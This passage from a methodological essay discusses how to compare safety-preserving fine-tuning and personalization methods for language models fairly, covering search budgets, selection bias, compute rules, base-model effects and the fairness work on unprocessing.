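| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.67 | 9.06 | 14.00 | 9.33 |

When both methods use LoRA, they tie on two of the five models, but the adaptive method leads on all five when both use full fine-tuning. Its average lead is 2.7 points with LoRA and 3.9 with full fine-tuning, compared with 3.4 in the mismatched comparison. A fairer comparison therefore doesn't always shrink a reported gain. The leads on single models are less certain, because a rate of 9% measured on 300 requests has a standard error of 1.7 points.

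A much simpler baseline, which fixed β at 0.9 throughout training, did about as well as the adaptive method on this test. Its attack success rate was 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive method. This is unsurprising because the adaptive method also sets β to about 0.9 when the risk score is near 1. The adaptive method should do better on harmless data, where it can lower β and learn more. Testing this would require training on a useful task with a range of fixed β values and measuring safety at each.

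Goel and colleagues trained with all the methods on GSM8K, but the results suggest that the training settings were poor. Plain fine-tuning lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on the test problems from 86.7% to 65.8% and raised its attack success rate from 1.4% to 29.0%. With the adaptive method, accuracy fell to 69.6% and the attack success rate rose to 19.0%. For three of the five models, the starting model dominates every fine-tuned version.

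Training a model on a test's training problems shouldn't lower its score on that test by 20 points. The paper's standard settings are a learning rate of 0.0001 and 20 passes through the data, and fewer passes might have preserved more of both accuracy and safety. Zhang and colleagues' results with SafeTune showed that harm can grow quickly with the number of passes. Goel and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness comes from training objectives that don't adapt to risk, but badly chosen learning rates and training lengths could explain part of it equally well.

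In a further test, they mixed small shares of harmful examples into Alpaca's instructions. The adaptive method had a lower attack success rate than constrained SFT in all 25 combinations of model and harmful share. However, for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was exactly 4.00 points in 14 of 15 cases. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce this pattern, so these figures need an explanation before they count as support for the method.

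### Results at different search budgets

Comparing methods only after tuning each one to its peak ignores the effort that tuning takes. S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that a comparison should include this effort. They studied optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. One optimizer may have an excellent best setting that is hard to find, while another performs nearly as well over a wide range of settings. Someone who can run only a few trials will usually do better with the second.

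Their benchmark defines an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many settings from the distribution, train a model with each, and store the results.
2. Draw k of the stored results at random and keep the best, which simulates a search with a budget of k trials.
3. Repeat the draw many times and average the best results.

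Repeating this for every k gives a curve of performance against search budget. On nine tasks, each optimizer's chance of giving the best result changed with the budget, and tuning more hyperparameters generally helped more as the budget grew. But tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most reliable option even at large budgets.

The same calculation works for the LoRA results on Gemma-3-1B. Each method has 12 stored accuracies, one for each learning rate from 0.000011 to 0.0063. If a researcher tries k of n settings at random, the i-th lowest result is the best of those tried with probability C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging the accuracies with these probabilities gives:

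| Learning rates tried | Vanilla LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 0.2 |

PiSSA has an advantage with a budget of one or three trials, even though the methods are equally good at their best. The size of the advantage depends on the range searched. PiSSA's lead after one trial would be 2.3 points without the three highest learning rates and 0.9 points without the three lowest. This is why S and colleagues want the developers of an optimizer to specify the search distribution along with the update rule.

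A similar curve for a safety method could show the best user fit found within k trials among models that meet a safety floor. It should also show how often a search finds no such model. A method that usually meets the floor at its first setting could be more useful to a provider than one whose best model fits users better, especially if the provider has to search again for each user.

Which hyperparameter is tuned matters as much as the number of trials. With PiSSA's learning rate fixed at 0.00002, changing the batch size on Gemma-3-1B never raised accuracy above 16.1%. Tuning the learning rate raised it to about 20.6% at each of the three batch sizes tested. A baseline may therefore be badly tuned even after a long search over batch sizes.

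### Luck in picking the best of many runs

A larger search also tends to inflate the best score more by chance. Suppose a researcher tests 20 settings that are all equally safe, and each safety score has a standard error of 0.018, the value calculated earlier for a harm rate measured on 700 prompts. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the setting with the best score will look about 0.034 safer than it is, on average.

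| Equal settings tried | Average overstatement of the best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.045 |

If researchers try 20 settings of their own method and three of a baseline, their method gains a false lead of about 0.018 on average. The bias is smaller when the errors are correlated, which is likely if every setting is tested on the same prompts. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the overstatement for 20 settings from 0.034 to 0.024.

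The peaks in the LoRA re-evaluation have this bias too, since each is the highest test accuracy on a grid. But the methods within each comparison had similar grids, so the bias should be roughly equal and mostly cancel, unless one method's results varied much more between runs.

On a chart of fit against safety, luck can create the appearance of a trade-off. If 20 identical systems have independent errors on both measures, the average number that no other system dominates is

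1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

A researcher would typically see a frontier of three or four points, running from high fit and low safety to the reverse, even though all the systems are the same. The frontier also overstates performance. With a standard error of 0.018 on each measure, the system with the highest sum of fit and safety scores about 0.024 above its true value on each.

Scoring the chosen systems on fresh prompts removes the part of the bias that comes from the test. Gupta and colleagues' frontier on hospital records lost most of its score when rescored this way. The researcher should report the fresh scores for all the chosen points, including any that another point now dominates, because dropping those points and redrawing the frontier would repeat the selection on the fresh scores.

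A developer who will deploy that exact model only needs to test it on fresh prompts, because a model that came out safer by chance is still safer on new prompts. To claim that the method or setting is better, a researcher also needs new training runs, because the next user's model won't be trained with the same lucky seed.

Splitting 700 prompts into two halves, one for choosing settings and one for reporting scores, raises the standard error of each score from 0.018 to 0.026. When there are few settings to choose from, this loss of precision may matter more than the bias that the split removes. Writing new prompts for the reported scores avoids the loss, and it adds little compute to a large search because only the chosen systems have to answer them.

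### What counts as equal effort

The simplest rule, which S and colleagues use, is to give every method the same number of trials. This favours methods with longer runs, because a run that takes four times as long still counts as one trial. It also favours methods with few hyperparameters, because a few trials cover more of their possible settings. Their conclusions held when they measured the budget in time instead, but their optimizers probably differed less in run time than safety methods do.

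Giving each method the same total compute favours methods whose runs use less of it. Entesari and Fazlyab found that AsFT takes nearly four times as long per training step as plain fine-tuning. The compute for 20 AsFT runs is therefore enough for about 77 plain runs, and so enough to try many combinations of learning rate and training length. If one of those combinations matched AsFT's safety and accuracy, AsFT would offer no advantage to a provider with that compute budget. Equal compute can put a new method at an unfair disadvantage, though, because its first implementation is often slow.

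Methods also differ in how much memory they need. Goel and colleagues found that constrained SFT takes as long as plain fine-tuning but needs twice the peak memory, because it keeps a copy of the reference model loaded. They reduced the memory use of their own activation-based method from 2.02 to 1.25 times that of plain fine-tuning by storing the reference model's outputs in advance. Those outputs take up about 74 gigabytes for 300 long examples.

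The reference model in constrained SFT doesn't change during training either, so storing its outputs should help there too. The constrained SFT formula uses only the probability of each word in the training answer, and storing these probabilities for the same 300 examples would take a few megabytes. The published difference in memory therefore partly reflects which method received the extra engineering.

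Comparing methods at equal inference compute favours those that use most of their compute during training. A fine-tuned model generates one answer per request. Best-of-eight sampling needs no training but generates eight, and Multi-Objective Decoding runs several models at once. A company that serves many requests should give inference compute the most weight, but it hardly matters to a researcher who needs a few thousand answers.

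Methods given equal compute can still differ in the data they use. Goel and colleagues trained their activation classifier on PROBE-Bench, a set of 11,332 labelled safe and harmful examples that they built for this purpose, while constrained SFT needs only the task data and the reference model. A researcher could separate the effect of the method from that of the data by giving the baseline the same examples, for instance by adding the safe ones to its training set. Giving every method these examples favours the methods that can use them. A developer who has no such data would learn more from a comparison in which no method has it.

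The same methods can rank differently under these rules, so researchers should state which one they used. Reporting the settings, time, fit and safety of every run would let readers apply another rule. It would also show whether some methods were tuned more than others, as in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, where PPO received more tuning than DPO but still performed worse.

### The cost of sweeps for individual users

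Repeating the sweep for every user multiplies all this computation. Four constraint thresholds, three seeds and 1,000 users require 4 × 3 × 1,000 = 12,000 training runs. If each run takes 2,000 steps at 282 milliseconds per step, the speed of Entesari and Fazlyab's method, the runs would take about 1,880 hours on one A100 processor. Testing each model on 700 harmful prompts adds 8.4 million answers. Searching over five learning rates raises the number of runs to 60,000, and adding a second method doubles that to 120,000.

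A researcher who only wants to compare methods on average doesn't need every user. Suppose users' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and repeated runs for one user vary by 5. With n users and m seeds for each, the variance of the average is

10²/n + 5²/(n·m).

With 150 runs for each threshold, 50 users with three seeds each give a standard error of 1.5 points, while 150 users with one seed each give 0.9. For a given number of runs, adding users always reduces the error more than adding seeds. Repeated seeds are still necessary for a few users, because otherwise a bad result can't be traced to the user's data or to an unlucky run.

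A provider can't determine from a sample which threshold suits a person outside it, but can use the sample to narrow the search. In the LoRA study, the variants' best learning rates kept a broadly similar order relative to vanilla LoRA across two combinations of model and task. The best rate also rose roughly in proportion to the batch size. A provider could use such regularities to find a learning rate on a few dozen pilot users and then vary only the safety threshold for everyone else. This would work poorly for people whose data differ a lot from the pilot users' data, and the provider would have to test those people's models separately.

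### Changing the trade-off without retraining

A developer can replace many runs with one by training a model that takes the user's weights as input. COS-DPO and MAESTRO, described earlier, train on randomly drawn weights, so a new set of weights requires no further training. The developer can then trace the whole curve by changing the input and testing the answers. The single run takes longer than training one user's adapter and needs its own search over learning rates. But even if it used as much compute as training 100 adapters, 20 attempts would use only as much as 2,000 of the 12,000 runs.

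The saving depends on whether a few weights describe the user well enough. Shenfeld and colleagues' method estimates these weights from ten responses, but it can't represent a preference outside its base reward functions. A conditioned model may also perform worse than a separately trained one for some weights. To measure the gap, a developer could train separate adapters for a small sample of users and compare them with the conditioned model at the same safety level.

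*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) proposes LARA, a method that moves the penalty weight from training to inference. LARA combines the reward that guides the model's answers with a safety cost multiplied by the penalty weight, λ. The developer can change λ without changing the model's weights.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest setting in which to see how this avoids retraining. The model writes several answers, and the system picks the one with the highest value of r − λ·c, where r is the user's reward and c the safety cost. Suppose three answers have these invented scores:

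| Answer | Reward | Safety cost | Chosen when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| detailed and risky | 0.9 | 0.6 | λ is below 0.5 |
| partly detailed | 0.7 | 0.2 | λ is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| refusal | 0.4 | 0 | λ is above 1.5 |

One set of stored scores gives the result for every λ, as it does for an output filter. Raising λ can also never select a costlier answer from the same set. If the system picks answer 1 at λ₁ and answer 2 at a larger λ₂, then

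r₁ − λ₁·c₁ ≥ r₂ − λ₁·c₂ and r₂ − λ₂·c₂ ≥ r₁ − λ₂·c₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)·(c₁ − c₂) ≥ 0, so c₂ is at most c₁. The average cost over a set of prompts therefore never rises as λ increases, and the developer can find the smallest λ that meets a limit by repeatedly halving the range. The developer should then check that the limit also holds on fresh prompts.

The saving is largest when all users share one underlying model, because the candidate answers and their safety costs are then the same for everyone and only the rewards differ. Eight answers to each of 700 prompts make 5,600 answers, compared with 8.4 million for the separately trained models. Scoring these answers with each of the 1,000 users' reward models still requires 5.6 million scores, but scoring an answer usually takes much less compute than generating one.

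Best-of-eight sampling uses extra compute on every request. If each answer takes one second of processor time, the seven extra answers per request would match the 1,880 hours of the training sweep after about 970 requests per user. A provider whose users send fewer requests than that would save compute with best-of-eight, while one with heavy users might do better to train adapters. Sampling also can't produce an answer that the shared model almost never writes, so a user with unusual preferences may gain little fit at any λ.

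## Comparisons across different base models

A provider also has to choose which model to adapt. If two methods were tested on different base models, a chart of their results doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The same problem arises when a chart shows several finished models, each at a single setting, and readers interpret the line through them as a trade-off within one model.

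### Nineteen models on one chart

*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong et al., 2026) plots personalization against privacy for 19 language models. Its benchmark, released in August 2026, has 150 synthetic users, each with a 12-week log of purchases, bookings and trips. A language model wrote the logs, guided by anonymised records from a commercial service platform. Each user asks two practical questions, such as one about a ticket refund, and the tested model answers with the user's whole log in its prompt.

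GPT-5.1 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The personalization score averages coverage (whether the answer addresses everything this user needs) and depth (whether it reasons from the user's data). An answer that anyone could have received scores 2. An answer that mentions relevant facts from the log but gives advice that would suit any other user equally well scores 3. Higher scores require conclusions drawn from the data. In one example, a user who has just bought sunscreen spray at the airport and spent the night in a children's themed hotel room asks for boarding advice less than two hours before a flight. An answer that warned about aerosol limits and gave tips for travelling with children scored 5. No real users said which answers they preferred, so the score measures how well a model uses a log, which is only a stand-in for per-user fit.

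The privacy score reflects how much an answer would make the user feel watched. GPT-5.1, the judge, treated remarks about the user's character or habits, such as "You frequently travel alone", as severe faults, reciting unnecessary records as moderate and lecturing the user as mild. An answer with none of these faults scores 5, and one that reads like a personal dossier scores 1. On a sample of 40 answers, the judge's rankings agreed with human annotators' rankings 76.6% of the time for personalization and 71.1% for privacy.

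Four models form the frontier. From most private to most personalized, they are OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 and Google's Gemini Flash. Zhang, Tong and colleagues divide the chart into regions at a score of 3.0 on each axis. Ten models score above 3.0 for personalization. Six of them, including Kimi-K2.6, also score above 3.0 for privacy and fall in the "balanced" region. The other four, including Gemini Flash, fall in the "aggressive" region.

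The threshold is lenient on privacy. A score of 3 means moderate offence, with a noticeable feeling of surveillance, so a model can count as balanced even if its typical answer makes the user uneasy. A provider willing to accept only mild offence would have to set the threshold at 4. Changing the threshold affects which models count as balanced but does not change the frontier.

### Choosing a model and adapting one

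A buyer who will use one of these models as it is, with full logs in the prompt, can choose directly from the chart. Choosing Kimi over Gemini Flash lowers personalization by 0.07 points and means using a model in the balanced region instead of the aggressive one. Even this choice depends on how the system supplies the log. The table gives personalization scores for the four frontier models under five ways of supplying it.

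| Model | No log | Summarised facts | 30 retrieved records | Full log | Relevant records only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.03 | 2.48 | 2.58 | 2.76 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.12 | 2.69 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 3.39 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.27 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.25 | 2.90 | 3.13 | 3.90 | 4.02 |

Gemini Flash scores higher than Kimi only with the full log. Kimi scores slightly higher in the other four arrangements and would dominate Gemini Flash there if it also kept its lead in privacy, but Zhang, Tong and colleagues scored privacy only with the full log. Their significance tests compare each model's privacy score with 3.0 rather than with the scores of neighbouring models, so they don't establish the order along the frontier.

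The chart doesn't show what would happen if a provider personalized one of these models more strongly. Suppose model P scores 2.8 for personalization and 4.5 for privacy, while model Q scores 3.8 and 3.0. P and Q differ in their training, and perhaps in how long their answers are, so the line between them doesn't show that gaining one point of personalization means losing 1.5 points of privacy. A better selection of records might raise P's personalization score to 3.4 without lowering its privacy score.

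The last column of the table makes this plausible. When the models received only the relevant records, all 19 personalized better than with the full log. They also had fewer irrelevant records to recite, which is one of the things that lowers the privacy score. Within a single model, then, both scores might rise together even though they move in opposite directions across models. (This column is an ideal case, because the benchmark's designers knew which records were relevant.)

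A true curve for each model would need little extra work. Scoring the privacy of the answers from the other four arrangements would take 4 × 19 × 300 = 22,800 judgements and no training. Every model received instructions to cite relevant details but avoid unnecessary disclosure, and a researcher could also run a sweep that varies the strength of that warning.

Such curves might also remove some models from the frontier. Kimi scores 2.27 for personalization without a log. Its answers can then hardly intrude on anyone, so suppose they score 5 for privacy. If the system gave Kimi the log for a random 31% of requests, its average personalization would match GPT-4o-mini's 2.76. Its privacy would average at least 4.4, since Kimi scores above 3.0 with the log. GPT-4o-mini would need a higher privacy score than this mixture to stay on the frontier.

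Privacy is only one part of safety. The benchmark's questions concern hotels, transport and official paperwork, so a model that answered every request for help with a weapon could still score 5. The privacy score covers the user's own discomfort and leaves out leaks to other people. Some users may like being told about their habits, and for them a lower privacy score might go with a better fit. The chart also doesn't show retained safety, which would require comparing each model's behavior before and after it received a log.

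### Final scores and changes from the base model

A good base model can raise a method's whole curve. Suppose a method has three settings that, on any model, raise per-user fit by 5, 10 and 15 points and lower safety by 1, 3 and 8 points. One research group applies it to a model with a fit of 50 and a safety of 84, and another applies it to a model with a fit of 55 and a safety of 94.

| Setting | Weaker base (fit, safety) | Stronger base (fit, safety) |
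| --- | --- | --- |
| mild | 55, 83 | 60, 93 |
| medium | 60, 81 | 65, 91 |
| strong | 65, 76 | 70, 86 |

At a fit of 65, the second group's safety score is 15 points higher than the first's. If the groups had given the method different names, readers would conclude that one technique dominates the other at every level of fit.

Reporting results as changes from the base model removes this advantage but can mislead in other ways. In the next example, one group tests method X on a strong model and another tests method Y on a weak one.

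| | Fit before | Fit after | Safety before | Safety after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X on the strong model | 60 | 70 | 94 | 88 |
| Y on the weak model | 50 | 66 | 55 | 65 |

X dominates Y on final scores, with a fit of 70 against 66 and a safety of 88 against 65. But Y dominates on changes from the base model, raising fit by 16 points and safety by 10, while X raised fit by 10 and lowered safety by 6. A developer who must deploy one of these two systems should use the final scores and choose the one that uses X. A developer choosing a method for another model can't rely on either ranking, because Y might have harmed X's stronger base model and X might have helped Y's weaker one.

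Testing the two missing combinations would settle the comparison for these models. If Y scored (73, 90) on the strong model and X scored (58, 60) on the weak one, Y would dominate on both. If Y scored only (68, 85) on the strong model, X would dominate there and Y on the weak model, so the better method would depend on the base model.

Once both methods have run on the same base, final scores and changes always agree about which is better. Let s₀ be the base model's safety, and s(X) and s(Y) its safety after each method. Then

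(s(X) − s₀) − (s(Y) − s₀) = s(X) − s(Y),

so the starting score drops out. The same holds for fit, and for averages over several base models if every method has run on all of them.

### Four methods on four base models

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested four adaptation methods, each on multiple base models. They adapted the models to public conversation datasets rather than to individual users. The methods were LoRA, IA³ (which learns to scale some of the model's internal signals), Prompt-Tuning (which places trained vectors before the prompt) and P-Tuning (a variation on Prompt-Tuning). The researchers measured safety as the share of responses to 330 harmful requests that an automatic classifier labelled safe.

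Before fine-tuning, safety scores were 94% for LLaMA, 92% for Gemma, 84% for Qwen and 55% for Mistral. Because of these differences, Taraghi and colleagues report changes relative to each base model, and they warn that a larger gain need not mean a better final score. LLaMA could gain at most 6 points and Mistral at most 45. According to its documentation, Mistral has no moderation mechanism, so a gain there is mostly added safety, and a developer can learn little from it about how well a method retains safety training.

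The effect of a method depended strongly on the model. P-Tuning caused its largest safety losses on Mistral, while LoRA and IA³ often made Mistral safer. LLaMA changed little under any method. Gemma was the only model with a statistically significant average decline. The same data filter also protected some models much better than others. So a shift measured on one base model can't simply be added to another's starting score, although the invented method in the first table allowed this.

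Taraghi and colleagues conclude that LoRA and IA³ are generally safer than the two prompt-based methods, and that training settings matter less than the method and the base model. Their follow-up weakens the conclusion about settings. They varied the size of the added component on one dataset, with all four base models and three runs of each. The table shows the average change in safety in percentage points.

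| Method | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA (rank 4, 8, 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt-Tuning (20, 50, 100 vectors) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-Tuning (20, 50, 100 vectors) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

With 20 vectors, P-Tuning harmed safety more than any other method tested. With 50 or more, it made the models safer on average, with a larger gain than IA³'s roughly 1 point. The difference between the P-Tuning settings wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with four base models. Still, testing every method on every model doesn't make a comparison fair if each method runs at a single setting. P-Tuning's accuracy on the study's fairness questions also fell more with 100 vectors than with 20, so the larger setting isn't better on every measure.

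Taraghi and colleagues couldn't train Gemma with DPO for technical reasons, so their comparison of tuning methods is partly a comparison of base models. They found that safety changes varied much less under DPO than under ordinary fine-tuning, with standard deviations of 3.45 and 9.85 points, but only the second figure includes Gemma, which had the clearest decline. They also removed 29 of 264 fine-tuned models, 10 because they failed to run properly and 19 because they had become useless in conversation. Removing them makes sense for studying how working models behave, but a provider would also want to know which methods produce the failures.

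Changes are also harder to interpret when a base model already scores near 100%. Child abuse content was among the safest categories before fine-tuning, at 98% on average, and had one of the largest declines afterwards. Three of the four base models scored 100% on this category, so their scores could only stay the same or fall. Each category has just 30 requests, and a perfect score on so few is partly luck, so some of the decline could appear on a new set of requests even if fine-tuning had no effect.

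### Removing the constraints from fairness methods

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compares methods that have different underlying models and different strengths of constraint. It studies classifiers that use tables of data to make predictions about people, such as whether someone has a high income. Such a classifier gives each person a score and answers yes if the score reaches a cut-off. The paper measures unfairness as the largest difference between any two racial groups in the share of true cases, or of false ones, that the classifier labels yes.

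The simplest remedy is postprocessing, which leaves the classifier unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. For any permitted gap between groups, a short calculation finds the cut-offs with the highest accuracy. Hundreds of later papers proposed more elaborate methods that change the data or the training. Many of these methods only reduce the gap, while researchers usually set postprocessing to close it completely, which lowers accuracy more. The newer methods sometimes also used better base models.

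Cruz and Hardt corrected for both differences with a step they call unprocessing. For a model trained for fairness, they chose the group cut-offs that maximized its accuracy, with no limit on the gap. This shows how good the model's scores are once the constraint is gone. In an invented example, A is an ordinary classifier and B has fairness training.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
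| A as trained | 83 | 38 |
| B as trained | 80 | 10 |
| B unprocessed | 82 | 35 |
| A postprocessed to B's gap | 81 | 10 |

As trained, neither model dominates the other. Without constraints, A is more accurate, which suggests that its scores are better. With new cut-offs, A matches B's gap and is still a point more accurate, so it dominates B.

In the full experiment, they combined four kinds of classifier with five fairness methods where the two were compatible. With the four plain classifiers, this gave 20 combinations. They then followed the same procedure on each of five datasets from the US census:

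1. Train each combination with 50 random hyperparameter settings, for 1,000 models in total.
2. Unprocess every model on validation data and select the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. Postprocess that model's scores at a series of permitted gaps, 0.01 apart, to trace a curve.
4. Compare the curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

On every dataset, the curve from this single model matched or dominated all the others within 95% confidence intervals. The result also held in six more tests, five with only two racial groups and one on medical survey data. The medical dataset was much smaller and its intervals were wide, so a match there is weaker evidence. If anything, the selection on the census data was biased against postprocessing, because any of the 1,000 rivals could have beaten the curve by chance on the test data.

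Fairness training may still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods benefit from more compute, since one took about ten times as long to train as the plain classifier. The results show that a developer could choose the size of the gap after training, and that this takes only seconds.

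Some of the two-group tests were too easy to be informative. On two datasets, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.01 with no constraint, so there was almost no trade-off to measure. The same happens in personalization. For the summaries in Dong and colleagues' study, for example, fitting to individual users did not reduce safety. Comparing safety methods requires users whose models become less safe without protection.

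### A similar test for personal models

Much of this design would transfer to models adapted to individual users. Every method should run on every base model, and all methods should start from the same checkpoint of each base. The checkpoint matters because the original models in Entesari and Fazlyab's study sometimes dominated the versions trained further. The comparison should include plain fine-tuning on the user's data, with the same search budget as the safety methods.

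A researcher could select the adapted model with the best fit on held-out choices, ignoring safety, and add an output filter. Varying the filter's threshold would trace a curve to compare with every safety method. Suppose the selected model has a fit of 75% and answers 40% of harmful requests. At one threshold, the filter catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 3% of the harmless ones. The system then answers 4% of harmful requests, and its fit is 0.97 × 75, or about 73%, if a blocked answer counts as a failure. It would dominate a specially trained model with a fit of 70% that answers 6% of harmful requests.

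The safety methods should be tested with the same filter, since a provider could combine the two. If the specially trained model still does worse than the simpler system when it uses the filter, its training offers no advantage over that system on this test.

The computation is manageable with a sample of users. Testing five methods on four base models at three settings for each of 50 users takes 3,000 training runs, a quarter of the 12,000 in the earlier example with 1,000 users. In addition to a combined chart, the researcher should draw one for each base model, because many providers can't switch models freely.

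### What has no counterpart in generated text

Cruz and Hardt could undo a fairness constraint because the classifier still gave everyone a score, and a new cut-off could turn the same scores into different decisions. A safety penalty used to fine-tune a language model can't be undone this way, because it has influenced the weights that produce every word. Scaling down the user's adapter doesn't isolate the penalty's effect either, because it also weakens the adaptation to the user. To compare the constrained model with an unconstrained one, a researcher has to train the unconstrained model separately.

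The theory behind the fairness result doesn't carry over to language models either. If a classifier's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting the cut-offs is close to the best way to meet a limit on the gap, though there are constructed exceptions. Cruz and Hardt tested neither text nor images. The theory concerns yes-or-no decisions, but a language model can answer the same request in countless ways, and a filter on the best-fitting model checks only one of them.

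Suppose a personal model giving the boarding advice in LUNAR recites the user's morning purchases before warning about the aerosol. A strict privacy filter would block the whole answer, including the useful warning. A model trained to be discreet could say that sprays over 100 millilitres have to go in checked baggage, without mentioning the shop. Changing the filter's threshold can't produce that answer, so a well-trained model could be above the filter's entire curve. Sampling several answers and choosing among them would narrow the difference if one of them was discreet.
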